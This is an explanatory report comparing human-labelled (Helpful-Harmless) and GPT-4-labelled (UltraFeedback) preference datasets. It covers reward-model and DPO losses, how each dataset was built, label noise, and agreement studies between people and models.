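# Human and Machine Preference Labels: How Well Training on AI-Labelled Data Transfers to Human-Labelled Data

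## Preference labels and how models are trained on them

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge body of writing. The resulting model is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Turning it into an assistant takes more training, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers. Most recipes then include preference training, in which developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, mark one answer in each pair as better, and adjust the model to favour answers like the marked ones.

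People made these labels at first, but since 2022 other language models have made a growing share of them. It matters whether a model trained on machine-made labels gives responses that people also prefer, or only ones that the labelling model rates highly. Much of the research uses two public datasets. The Helpful-Harmless data (HH), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, records the choices of paid online workers. UltraFeedback, which researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere released in 2023, records scores from OpenAI's GPT-4 model.

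### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of a request (the prompt), two answers to it, and a preference label that records which answer a labeller picked. For example, the prompt might be "Can I freeze cooked rice?" The first answer is "Yes. Cool it quickly, seal it in a bag and eat it within a month or so." The second is "People all over the world eat rice." If the labeller picks the first, it is called the chosen answer and the second is called the rejected answer.

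The prompt, the answers and the ranking can each have a different source. The prompt might come from a user with a real question, a crowdworker paid to think of one, an older dataset or a model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the answers and the ranking can come from people, language models or votes on public web posts.

The phrase "human data" can obscure who wrote the prompts, who wrote the answers and who labelled them. In HH, crowdworkers wrote the prompts and chose the better answers, but Anthropic's language models wrote the answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they trained their preference models only on model-written samples. UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, takes its prompts from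 six existing datasets and its answers from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Since models wrote the answers in both, the contrast between the "human" and "machine" datasets is in the labels and, in part, the prompts. Some other datasets do have human-written answers, such as the Stanford Human Preferences data, which pairs comments from the discussion site Reddit.

### From scores to a loss

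The classic way to learn from preference pairs uses a reward model. Developers give a language model a new output layer that produces a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The dataset records which answer was chosen in each pair but contains no scores, so training requires a way to relate choices to scores.

That something is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and supposes that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, so that scores can take any value, turns this into

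$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers the first answer, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change it, so a single reward score has no meaning on its own.

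Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(s_w-s_l)\big],$$

where $s_w=r_\phi(x,y_w)$ is the score of the chosen answer $y_w$, $s_l=r_\phi(x,y_l)$ is the score of the rejected answer $y_l$, $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over its pairs, $\phi$ the adjustable weights of the reward model and $\log$ the natural logarithm.

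Suppose the reward model currently gives the useful answer in the rice pair a score of 1.2 and the useless one 0.4. The predicted probability that a judge prefers the useful answer is then $\sigma(1.2 - 0.4) = \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the labeller had marked the useless answer by mistake, the same scores would give the recorded choice a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the recorded choice. This is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the mistaken one, so the mistaken label produces a gradient more than twice as large.

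The loss does not include who made the label, so it treats a crowdworker's choice and a GPT-4 judgement the same way. It also omits most other details about the label. For example, the HH workers could state how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores does not affect accuracy, so the rice pair counts as correct whether the scores are 1.2 and 0.4 or 9 and −9.

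Reward models can keep most of this kind of accuracy even when many training labels are randomly wrong. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the training labels in four datasets and trained reward models on the results. Depending on the base model, those trained on UltraFeedback kept 93 to 95% of their best accuracy, and those trained on HH kept 79 to 93%. The models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5, but the order of the answers mostly stayed the same. This is largely because random flips shrink a majority but don't reverse it, as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. For example, if 80% of careful labellers would pick answer A and 30% of the labels then flip at random, A still gets 62% of the labels on average ($0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3$).

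Collecting more labels does not correct a labeller's consistent bias. If GPT-4 favours longer answers, training on more GPT-4 labels will only teach the model that preference more thoroughly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic data is the reverse. The rule is useful but slightly understates human bias. Bai and colleagues, for example, noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

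### Training the answering model: PPO and DPO

A reward model only scores answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, uses those scores to train the answering model. The answering model generates new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and PPO updates the answering model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, grows as the answering model moves away from its SFT starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to that model's training data.

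Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the problem PPO tries to solve, high reward with a penalty for drift, has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability with which a model produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen SFT model, $\pi^*$ is the ideal tuned model, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is hopelessly expensive. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives

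$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ appears in both and cancels. What remains is a loss on the answering model itself. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\rho_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio between an answer's probability now and its probability under the SFT model. The loss is then

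$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$ This is the reward-model loss again, with "how much more likely has this answer become since SFT" in the place of the score. At the start nothing has changed, both ratios are 1, and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If training triples the probability of the chosen rice answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.61.

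The source of a dataset's answers affects PPO and DPO differently. PPO uses the answers to train a reward model, then trains the answering model on text it generates itself. DPO trains the answering model directly on the dataset's answers, which other models may have written, and changes the probability of their exact wording. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, but lowers the rejected one more. Results from the two methods are therefore not quite interchangeable as evidence about a dataset.

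### Where AI feedback came from

Letting a language model supply the labels, now called AI feedback, goes back in this form to *Constitutional AI* by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), also from Anthropic. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels for harm. They wrote about ten principles in plain English, then gave a model a provocative prompt, two candidate answers and one of the principles as a multiple-choice question. The model's choice became the preference label. Humans still labelled helpfulness, so the reward model was trained on both kinds of label. Before relying on the method, they had tested models on 438 comparisons with known better answers, and large models that reasoned step by step came close to a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

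One of their motives was speed. Changing the objective in a human pipeline requires collecting new labels, whereas with principles it requires only editing a sentence and running the model again. Cost was another reason to use AI labels. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) gave a more cautious earlier estimate that AI labels were over ten times cheaper. Either difference is large enough to let more researchers collect preference data. Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback because researchers outside the large companies could not afford human labels in quantity. They collected more than a million pieces of GPT-4 feedback, counting both scores and written critiques.

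AI feedback has spread more because it is cheap than because anyone has shown that it works as well as human feedback. Lambert describes it as a default method in the published literature, but also reports that companies still regard human data as a substantial advantage over competitors.

### Two forms of transfer

Transfer is how well what a model learned from one dataset applies to another with different prompts, answers or labellers. It has two forms, and studies often report one while readers have the other in mind.

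One way to measure transfer is to train a reward model on dataset A and count how often its preferences match the labels on the pairs in dataset B. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four human-labelled sets, including the helpful part of HH. The result is a pairwise accuracy, which is easy to compute and compare. Because people disagree about which answer is better, the realistic ceiling is below 100%.

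The other form applies to the tuned assistant. People compare its answers to new prompts with a rival's and say which they prefer. The share it wins is its win rate, and 50% means a tie. Many studies save money by replacing the people with a judge model, a language model that picks the better answer. But if GPT-4 both made the training labels and judges the outcome, a high win rate may show only that the assistant has learned GPT-4's preferences.

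Higher accuracy on preference pairs does not guarantee a better assistant. Ivison and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another of the same size on a mixture of datasets. On RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs for testing reward models, the first scored 61.0 and the second 79.8. They then used each reward model to tune an assistant with PPO. The assistant tuned with the higher-scoring reward model averaged 61.6 across their benchmarks, while the other averaged 62.2. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from comparing two models as labellers. One scored 94.3 on RewardBench and the other 84.0, but the assistant trained on the higher-scoring model's labels was worse by 1.4 points on average. Both studies measured the assistants on benchmarks, mostly automatic ones, so they do not show which assistants people would have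 preferred. Their results are still enough reason not to use pairwise accuracy as a substitute for measuring the quality of the finished model.

### Why two datasets are not an experiment

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and crowdworkers labelled HH, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size. If a model tuned on UltraFeedback beats one tuned on HH, better labels may therefore not be the reason. Shen et al. measured how similar the two answers in each pair are and found far more very similar pairs in HH, where the answers come from a single family of models, than in UltraFeedback. Two versions each of the prompts, answers and labels would give eight possible datasets. Comparing HH with UltraFeedback covers only two of these, which differ in all three respects, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributes to the result. He et al. criticize the field more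 broadly on these grounds, arguing that gains researchers credit to better labels may come from unmeasured changes in the prompts or answers.

Crowdworkers preferred the assistant in *Constitutional AI* to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. But that assistant had also gone through a stage of criticising and rewriting its own answers, so the AI labels alone may not explain the preference. Lee and colleagues fairly object that the work never compared human and AI feedback directly.

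To address this, they kept the prompts and answers of existing human-labelled datasets, including HH, and had a model label the same pairs again. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and tuned an assistant against each reward model. Other designs are less controlled but broader or cheaper. Ivison et al., for instance, tuned the same starting model on 14 whole datasets in turn. He et al. varied the prompts, the selection of answer pairs and the labelling method one at a time.

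| Design | What stays the same | What changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement study | Prompts and answers | The labeller; no training takes place | Whether the disagreements matter once a model learns from them |
| Cross-dataset test of a reward model | The reward model | Prompts, answers and labels of the test set | Which change caused a drop in accuracy |
| Label swap | Prompts, answers, training method | The labeller | Whether the result holds for other prompts and answers |
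| Comparison of tuned models | Starting model, training method, evaluation | The whole dataset | Which ingredient made the difference |
| Test of another cause | As much as possible, including the labeller | Answer length, style, source of the answers or choice of pairs | How much of the human-machine gap that cause explains |

The label swap is the cleanest of these for comparing labellers, but the evidence from it covers a narrow range of prompts. Lee and colleagues drew their evaluation prompts from held-out parts of the same datasets, so their result applies to familiar kinds of request. Adding machine labels to human-labelled data is also cheaper than the reverse. At Lambert's prices, having people relabel UltraFeedback's roughly 340,000 pairs would cost at least $340,000, while having a model label the same number would cost under $3,400. Researchers therefore have reason to start from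 pairs that people have already labelled, which limits the evidence to the prompts and answers in older human datasets.

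## How UltraFeedback and the Helpful-Harmless data were built

For the Helpful-Harmless data, Anthropic had crowdworkers use a chat interface and mostly let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful. The UltraFeedback team wrote a scoring guide for each of four qualities and had GPT-4 apply it to a quarter of a million answers. The two teams also gathered their prompts and answers in very different ways.

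### UltraFeedback's prompts

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public collections.

| Source | What it contains | Number taken |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share | 20,000 |
| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that a language model rewrote to make them harder | 10,000 |
| UltraChat | Conversations that language models generated | 10,000 |
| FLAN | Academic language tasks rephrased as instructions | 3,000 from its step-by-step reasoning part, plus 10 per task from three other parts |
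| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | All |
| FalseQA | Questions that rest on a false premise | The whole training set |

The stated numbers add up to 43,000, which leaves about 21,000 prompts. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions and FalseQA is also small, so most of the remainder must be FLAN tasks. Roughly 31% of the prompts come from people's own conversations with a chatbot, and another 31% come from text that a language model wrote or rewrote. Most of the rest are academic exercises.

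Every UltraFeedback conversation is a single turn, with one request and one answer. Cui and colleagues attribute this to limited time and budget. They also did not deliberately add safety-related prompts, and they warn that a model trained on the data may still produce toxic or unethical text when a user pushes for it. A model tuned on UltraFeedback alone probably gets few examples of good refusals.

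TruthfulQA causes a different problem, because researchers use it to test finished models and UltraFeedback contains all of it. The team removed 48 prompts that shared a run of 13 words with a test set, but it checked only three test sets, AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and advised users to check any others themselves. A TruthfulQA score is therefore hard to trust for any model tuned on the full dataset.

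### Where UltraFeedback's answers come from

The team sent each prompt to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool had three commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), ten models from the family that began with Meta's LLaMA, and four others: MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B.

The team deliberately included some of these models in several sizes, such as LLaMA2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models from one family tend to write alike, so if a family always gave good answers, a reward model could learn to recognise its style and ignore quality. With both weak and strong models from a family, the same style appears in winning and losing answers.

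GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models in the pool. Since four models were drawn for each prompt, it would have answered about 24% of the prompts, and on those it scored its own answer alongside three others. Cui and colleagues report that the GPT models scored highest on all four qualities. They were probably the best models in the pool at the time, so the scores alone don't show whether GPT-4 favoured them.

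The team also added a randomly chosen principle to the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. They wrote one example of each kind of principle by hand and had GPT-4 write ten more. The hand-written principle on truthfulness is an instruction never to make up facts. Another is to end the answer with a confidence percentage, so an UltraFeedback answer that ends with "Confidence: 80%" most likely had that kind of principle in its prompt. The team drew a principle separately for each answer, so two answers in a pair can come from different models given different instructions.

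### How GPT-4 scored the answers

GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received a description of what the scores mean for each quality. For instruction-following, a 1 means the answer is irrelevant, a 3 means it partially complies and a 5 means it meets every requirement. GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt at once, which was meant to keep its scoring consistent, and had to give a reason for each score.

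One prompt asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4 scored four replies for instruction-following, giving a 3 to Falcon-40B-Instruct's two-sentence reply, a 4 to its own, and a 5 each to those from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B. It marked down Falcon's reply and its own for lack of detail. The two replies with full marks were the longest. LLaMA2's opened with a greeting, gave a numbered list and twice told the user to consult a health professional. A person who wanted a quick answer could reasonably have ranked the four in the opposite order. GPT-4 did not favour its own reply here, though this is only one example.

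Cui and colleagues made preference pairs by averaging the four scores of each answer and marking the answer with the higher average as chosen. Each prompt's four answers make six possible pairs, so the prompts could have given about 384,000 pairs, but the dataset yields 340,025. The missing 11% are presumably ties, which are common because an average of four whole numbers from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values.

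Averaging also hides trade-offs. An answer that scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for helpfulness ties with one that has those two scores reversed, as long as their other scores match. A one-point difference on a single quality is enough to decide which answer in a pair is preferred.

When Cui and colleagues trained their own reward model, they put some of the lost detail back. They used the usual Bradley-Terry loss but subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the two rewards:

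$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

The margin, which HH lacks, is the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two answers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a reward 0.8 higher than the other, the loss is 0.37 without a margin and 0.55 with $m=0.5$. Training therefore pushes the rewards further apart when GPT-4's scores differ more.

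### Scoring errors and the versions people train on

GPT-4 also critiqued the answers one at a time, ending each critique with an overall score from 1 to 10. UltraFeedback therefore has two ratings for every answer, the average of the four scores and the overall score, and these can differ. Cui and colleagues recommend the four separate scores.

The choice between them matters because an error in the first release gave some answers an overall score of 10 despite scathing critiques. The data company Argilla noticed the mismatch in late 2023, and the UltraFeedback team then corrected the scores. Pairs built from the overall scores before the correction included some in which the chosen answer was bad.

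Many people train on a "binarized" version of UltraFeedback, which keeps one pair of answers per prompt. Hugging Face made a popular one for its Zephyr model. It used the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Argilla's version used the average of the four scores instead, and its cleaned edition also left out the TruthfulQA prompts. Two studies that report training on UltraFeedback may therefore have used different pairs.

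Another weakness is that some UltraFeedback pairs give the chosen and rejected answers the same score, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. The label for those pairs is arbitrary.

### Who labelled the Helpful-Harmless data

Bai and colleagues collected the Helpful-Harmless (HH) data through a chat window. A worker typed a message, saw two replies, picked one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

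Anthropic recruited workers from the freelance site Upwork and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, where it invited people in the United States with the site's "Master" qualification. When Anthropic began to choose regular workers, the 20 or so busiest accounted for about 80% of the data. The regular group eventually had about 30 members, half of them from Upwork, although the Mechanical Turk half did most of the comparisons. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers took part less regularly and mainly tried to provoke harmful answers.

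Anthropic surveyed the regular crowdworkers, and 28 replied. Of these, 25 were under 45, 20 had a college or graduate degree and 19 were white. The helpfulness data thus largely reflects the preferences of a few dozen people, most of them American.

Anthropic picked these workers for their writing, guessing that people who write well and hold interesting conversations would also judge answers well. Reading a few conversations was also easier than checking labels. The researchers said they wanted variety, and hoped that a large, loosely supervised dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one.

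### What the helpfulness workers did

For the helpfulness data, workers asked the assistant for any help it could give in text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision. They then picked the more helpful and honest reply.

Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" mostly to the crowdworkers, but gave them a guide with worked examples. In one, a user with a cat has just got a dog and wants the two to get along. Anthropic rejects a reply that consists of an invented web link, a reply with a made-up statistic about pet owners, and a reply in which the assistant claims to have a son called Cody who is good with animals. It praises a reply that recommends introducing the animals slowly and seeing a professional if serious problems come up.

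The guide also warned that the assistant had no internet access and would often fabricate websites. This warning evidently had limited influence on the workers' choices, since they liked responses with dead links.

Partway through the project, Anthropic sent the regular workers a list of things to try, such as asking for a text in a different style, pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it, or asking the assistant whether it had a family. The list also included nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. Some of HH's prompts therefore came from researchers' suggestions, so the mix of topics differs slightly from what users would produce on their own.

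### The three tranches of HH

Almost all the answers came from Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter models. These models improved during the project, and Bai and colleagues divide the data accordingly.

| Tranche | How the answering models worked | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model that Anthropic had trained to act as if it had just read examples of good assistant dialogue | 44,000 | 42,000 |
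| Rejection sampling | The same model wrote several replies, usually 16, and an early reward model selected the best | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models that Anthropic had already tuned on human preferences and updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

A reward model had already influenced the answers in about 63% of the helpfulness comparisons, either because it was used to select them or because it was used to train the model that wrote them. The people who labelled the later tranches were therefore choosing between replies that matched earlier workers' preferences. These later comparisons are harder because most of the obviously bad replies were gone.

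A few answers in HH contain human wording. During the online phase, Upwork workers could edit one of the replies, and Anthropic recorded the edited version as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of the online data, or under 2% of all helpfulness comparisons.

### Marking the worse answer

In the harmlessness task, workers tried to make the assistant misbehave, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or coaxing it into abusive language. At every turn they picked the *more harmful* of two replies, which then continued the conversation. Anyone who trains a model to be harmless has to reverse these labels, so that the reply the worker picked becomes the rejected one. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues later summarised the task as labelling the more helpful or more harmless response, without mentioning the reversal.

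Because each conversation continues from the worse reply, the later comparisons come from an exchange that has already gone wrong. A model trained on them learns which of two replies does less damage at that point, but gets fewer examples of an assistant that handles a bad request well from the start and keeps doing so. Anthropic chose this set-up to explore bad behaviour thoroughly. Bai and colleagues came to think that it had made a model that was both helpful and harmless harder to train, and they advised others to have workers pick the better reply.

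The helpful and harmless parts of HH conflict. Reward models trained mainly on one part did much worse than chance on the other, probably because a polite refusal often loses in a helpfulness pair but wins in a harmlessness pair. Training on a mixture of both largely solved the problem. A result on "HH" is still hard to interpret unless the study specifies which part it used. Cui and colleagues, for instance, used only the helpful part.

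### The two datasets side by side

| | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sources | Crowdworkers writing for the project | Six existing datasets |
| Topics | Open-ended requests for help; attempts to provoke harmful answers | Mostly information seeking, then coding and reasoning |
| Turns | Several, with about four comparisons per conversation | One |
| Safety content | About 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, 27% of the total | None added on purpose |
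| Answering models | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models at successive stages of training | Four per prompt from a pool of 17, from many developers |
| Labeller | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 |
| Label format | A choice between two answers, without the weakest preferences | Four scores from 1 to 5 with reasons, plus a critique and an overall score from 1 to 10 |
| Pairs | About 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | 340,025 |
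| Average answer length | 94.6 tokens (helpful part) | 305.3 tokens |

UltraFeedback's answers are more than three times as long as those in the helpful part of HH. In both projects the answers existed before anyone labelled them, so the labellers did not set their length. Cui and colleagues also give lengths for other human-labelled datasets, from 36.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's summaries to 221.1 for the OpenAssistant conversations. Length seems to depend on the task and on who or what wrote the answers. Labellers can still favour the longer answer in a pair.

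The average prompt is almost the same length in the helpful part of HH (185.7 tokens) and in UltraFeedback (185.1). This is probably a coincidence, because a prompt in HH presumably includes the conversation so far, while a prompt in UltraFeedback is a single request that may contain a whole passage to work on.

Each dataset also holds less independent evidence than its number of pairs suggests. At four comparisons per conversation, the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons come from only about 30,000 conversations. UltraFeedback's 340,025 pairs come from combining the same four answers to each prompt into five or six pairs, so one wrong score can mislabel several pairs.

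### What the prompts ask for

Djuhera and colleagues used the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to sort prompts by topic in UltraFeedback and four other preference datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs). They did not include HH, so they give no comparable figures for its prompts.

In UltraFeedback, 49.1% of the prompts are requests for information, 13.4% concern coding and 9.8% reasoning. Creative writing makes up 6.3%, requests for advice 3.9% and mathematics 3.6%. The model rated more than three-quarters of the prompts as good or excellent, meaning clear and specific.

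HelpSteer is a useful comparison because people scored its answers. It has 10,681 prompts, mostly from ShareGPT, and more than 1,000 annotators. Information seeking makes up 50.8% of its prompts, almost the same share as in UltraFeedback. It has less coding (5.2%) and reasoning (3.4%) than UltraFeedback, and more advice (6.8%) and role playing (5.1% against 1.5%). About 35% of its prompts were rated average or worse, many because they were vague or lacked context. So a human-labelled dataset can have much the same topics as UltraFeedback, and the contrast with HH has more to do with how Anthropic collected its prompts than with who labelled the data.

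Djuhera and colleagues also found that a safety classifier rated 95 to 98% of the samples in each dataset as safe, which fits UltraFeedback's lack of deliberate safety prompts. HH would surely have scored lower, since workers wrote a large part of it to provoke harmful responses.

### Pairs that a reward model disputes

In the same study, Djuhera and colleagues scored both answers in every pair with a reward model called FsfairX. The chosen answer got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs in each of UltraFeedback, TuluDPO, ORPO and HelpSteer. The researchers call the other pairs misaligned and conclude that such pairs are common and harm training.

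Where the reward model FsfairX disagrees with GPT-4, either could be wrong, so the disagreement doesn't show that a fifth or more of UltraFeedback's labels are wrong. FsfairX is also a less independent check than the study suggests, because its developers trained it on several datasets that included both HH and UltraFeedback. It had probably seen many of these labels before and still disagreed with a good number of them. This is normal when labels are noisy, since training produces scores that fit most pairs but don't fit the rest.

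HelpSteer's human scores led to a similar rate of disagreement on this test, so the result gives no reason to think that GPT-4 is an unusually careless labeller. The comparison may slightly favour UltraFeedback, because the study does not list HelpSteer among FsfairX's training datasets.

Removing the disputed pairs and training again is a better test of whether they matter. Djuhera and colleagues tried this on HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset, keeping only the pairs where FsfairX's ranking matched the human label and tuning two models with DPO. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.7 points for a Llama model and 0.4 for a Qwen model, despite the smaller training set. When they instead kept the pairs with the largest difference in reward, scores fell by 1.1 and 0.7 points. The disputed pairs therefore seem to include some real errors, but the gains from removing them are small enough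 that chance may account for part of them.

They then built UltraMix, a mixture of about 190,000 pairs from all five of their original datasets, selecting pairs by prompt quality, topic and whether FsfairX agreed with the label. The Llama model averaged 56.0 across 14 benchmarks after training on UltraMix, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, and 51.4 for UltraFeedback. Because UltraMix differs from its sources in several ways, this result can't show how much the label check contributed. Still, it suggests that selecting pairs from existing datasets can matter more than choosing between some of those datasets.

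### How far to trust a "human" label

Labelling projects commonly test workers against a set of answers with agreed "golden" labels. Bai and colleagues found this hard to do for HH, since every worker had different conversations. They tried having workers review each other's choices, but people who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because good replies on those subjects are harder to tell apart. In the end, Anthropic did not filter workers by label quality. When its researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, though they suspected that this sample was harder than the rest of the data.

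Another problem with more recent human data is that workers may have used a chatbot to produce it. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that firms had removed several contractors from OpenAI projects for doing this. Such projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Their work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies, and the rules forbid them to use AI for it. One contractor said that colleagues lose their jobs over it "all the time". Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox interviewed, said that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

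Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, described paying no attention and choosing at random, or picking the worst reply on purpose. If 10% of the labels come from people who choose at random, about 5% of all labels are wrong, and reward models still train well with that much random error. If the same people always pick the worse reply, 10% of all labels are wrong.

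Labels from a chatbot are harder to deal with because they look sensible. They add the chatbot's consistent biases to data meant to record people's preferences, and they make people and models seem to agree more than they do. For example, if people and GPT-4 disagree on 30% of pairs, but a fifth of the "human" labels secretly came from GPT-4, comparing the two sets of labels will show disagreement on only 24%.

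We don't know how common this is. Cox relied on four anonymous contractors and some internal documents, which give no rate. The companies may not know either. According to one of the documents, AI detection tools are unreliable, and reviewers should judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. HH probably doesn't have this problem, because Anthropic published its account of the data in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, when few crowdworkers had a capable chatbot to ask.

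## Agreement studies: people and models judging the same pairs

The simplest way to compare human and machine labellers is to give them the same pairs and count how often they agree. The agreement rate means little on its own because people also disagree with one another.

### UltraFeedback's check against three students

Cui and colleagues had three undergraduate and graduate students judge each of 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss, and compared the students' judgments with GPT-4's and with one another's. With three options, random guessing gives 33% agreement.

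| Judge | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Majority of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.2% | 60.8% | 59.1% | 68.6% |
| Student 1 | – | 58.1% | 54.7% | 60.3% |
| Student 2 | 58.1% | – | 55.4% | 63.3% |
| Student 3 | 54.7% | 55.4% | – | 62.0% |

GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, while two students agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. The last column compares GPT-4 with the majority of the three students, but compares each student with a panel of the other two students and GPT-4.

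Cui and colleagues conclude from the 68.6% that GPT-4 reflects people's collective preferences better than their individual ones. A judge needs no special insight to do this. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A in every pair, and a judge always picks A. The judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, but with the majority of three random people 78% of the time, because a single dissenter is outvoted. Two random people agree with each other only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), so the judge also agrees with people more often than they agree with one another.

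The relevant agreement rate depends on how the labels will be used. HH records one worker's choice for each pair, so a reward model tested on HH has to match individual workers' choices. For that purpose, GPT-4's 59.7% agreement rate is more relevant than its 68.6% rate.

Some pairs have no majority because all three students chose differently. Cui and colleagues dropped these pairs, apparently 34 out of 300, from a later analysis. If the 68.6% was also calculated without them, part of the rise comes from excluding the hardest pairs.

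A sample of 400 pairs gives each rate a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to show that GPT-4 was not guessing, but probably not that it matched the students better than they matched one another. Only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback (the rest came from three test sets), so a rate for those 100 alone would have a margin of about ten points. Three students are also a very small sample of people, and adding more pairs would not fix that.

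The students also judged more pairs to be ties than GPT-4 did, so some of the disagreement is about whether the answers differ enough to matter rather than which is better. Since UltraFeedback's training pairs leave out ties, the 59.7% agreement rate may understate how often students would agree with GPT-4 if they had to choose.

### The limit that human disagreement sets

For HH, the comparable figure is the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with similar projects.

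The 63% is less agreement beyond chance than GPT-4's 59.7%, because the HH labellers had only two options and guessing would already give 50%. As a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, the researchers and crowdworkers reached 26%, GPT-4 and the students reached 40%, and the students reached 34% with one another. The comparison is rough because the pairs were different.

When people disagree this much, no reward model can match all their labels. We can estimate the best possible accuracy from the agreement rate if we make an assumption about where labels come from. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual assumption in *How Humans Help LLMs*. For each pair, some share of the population prefers the first answer, and each label is the choice of one person drawn at random from that population.

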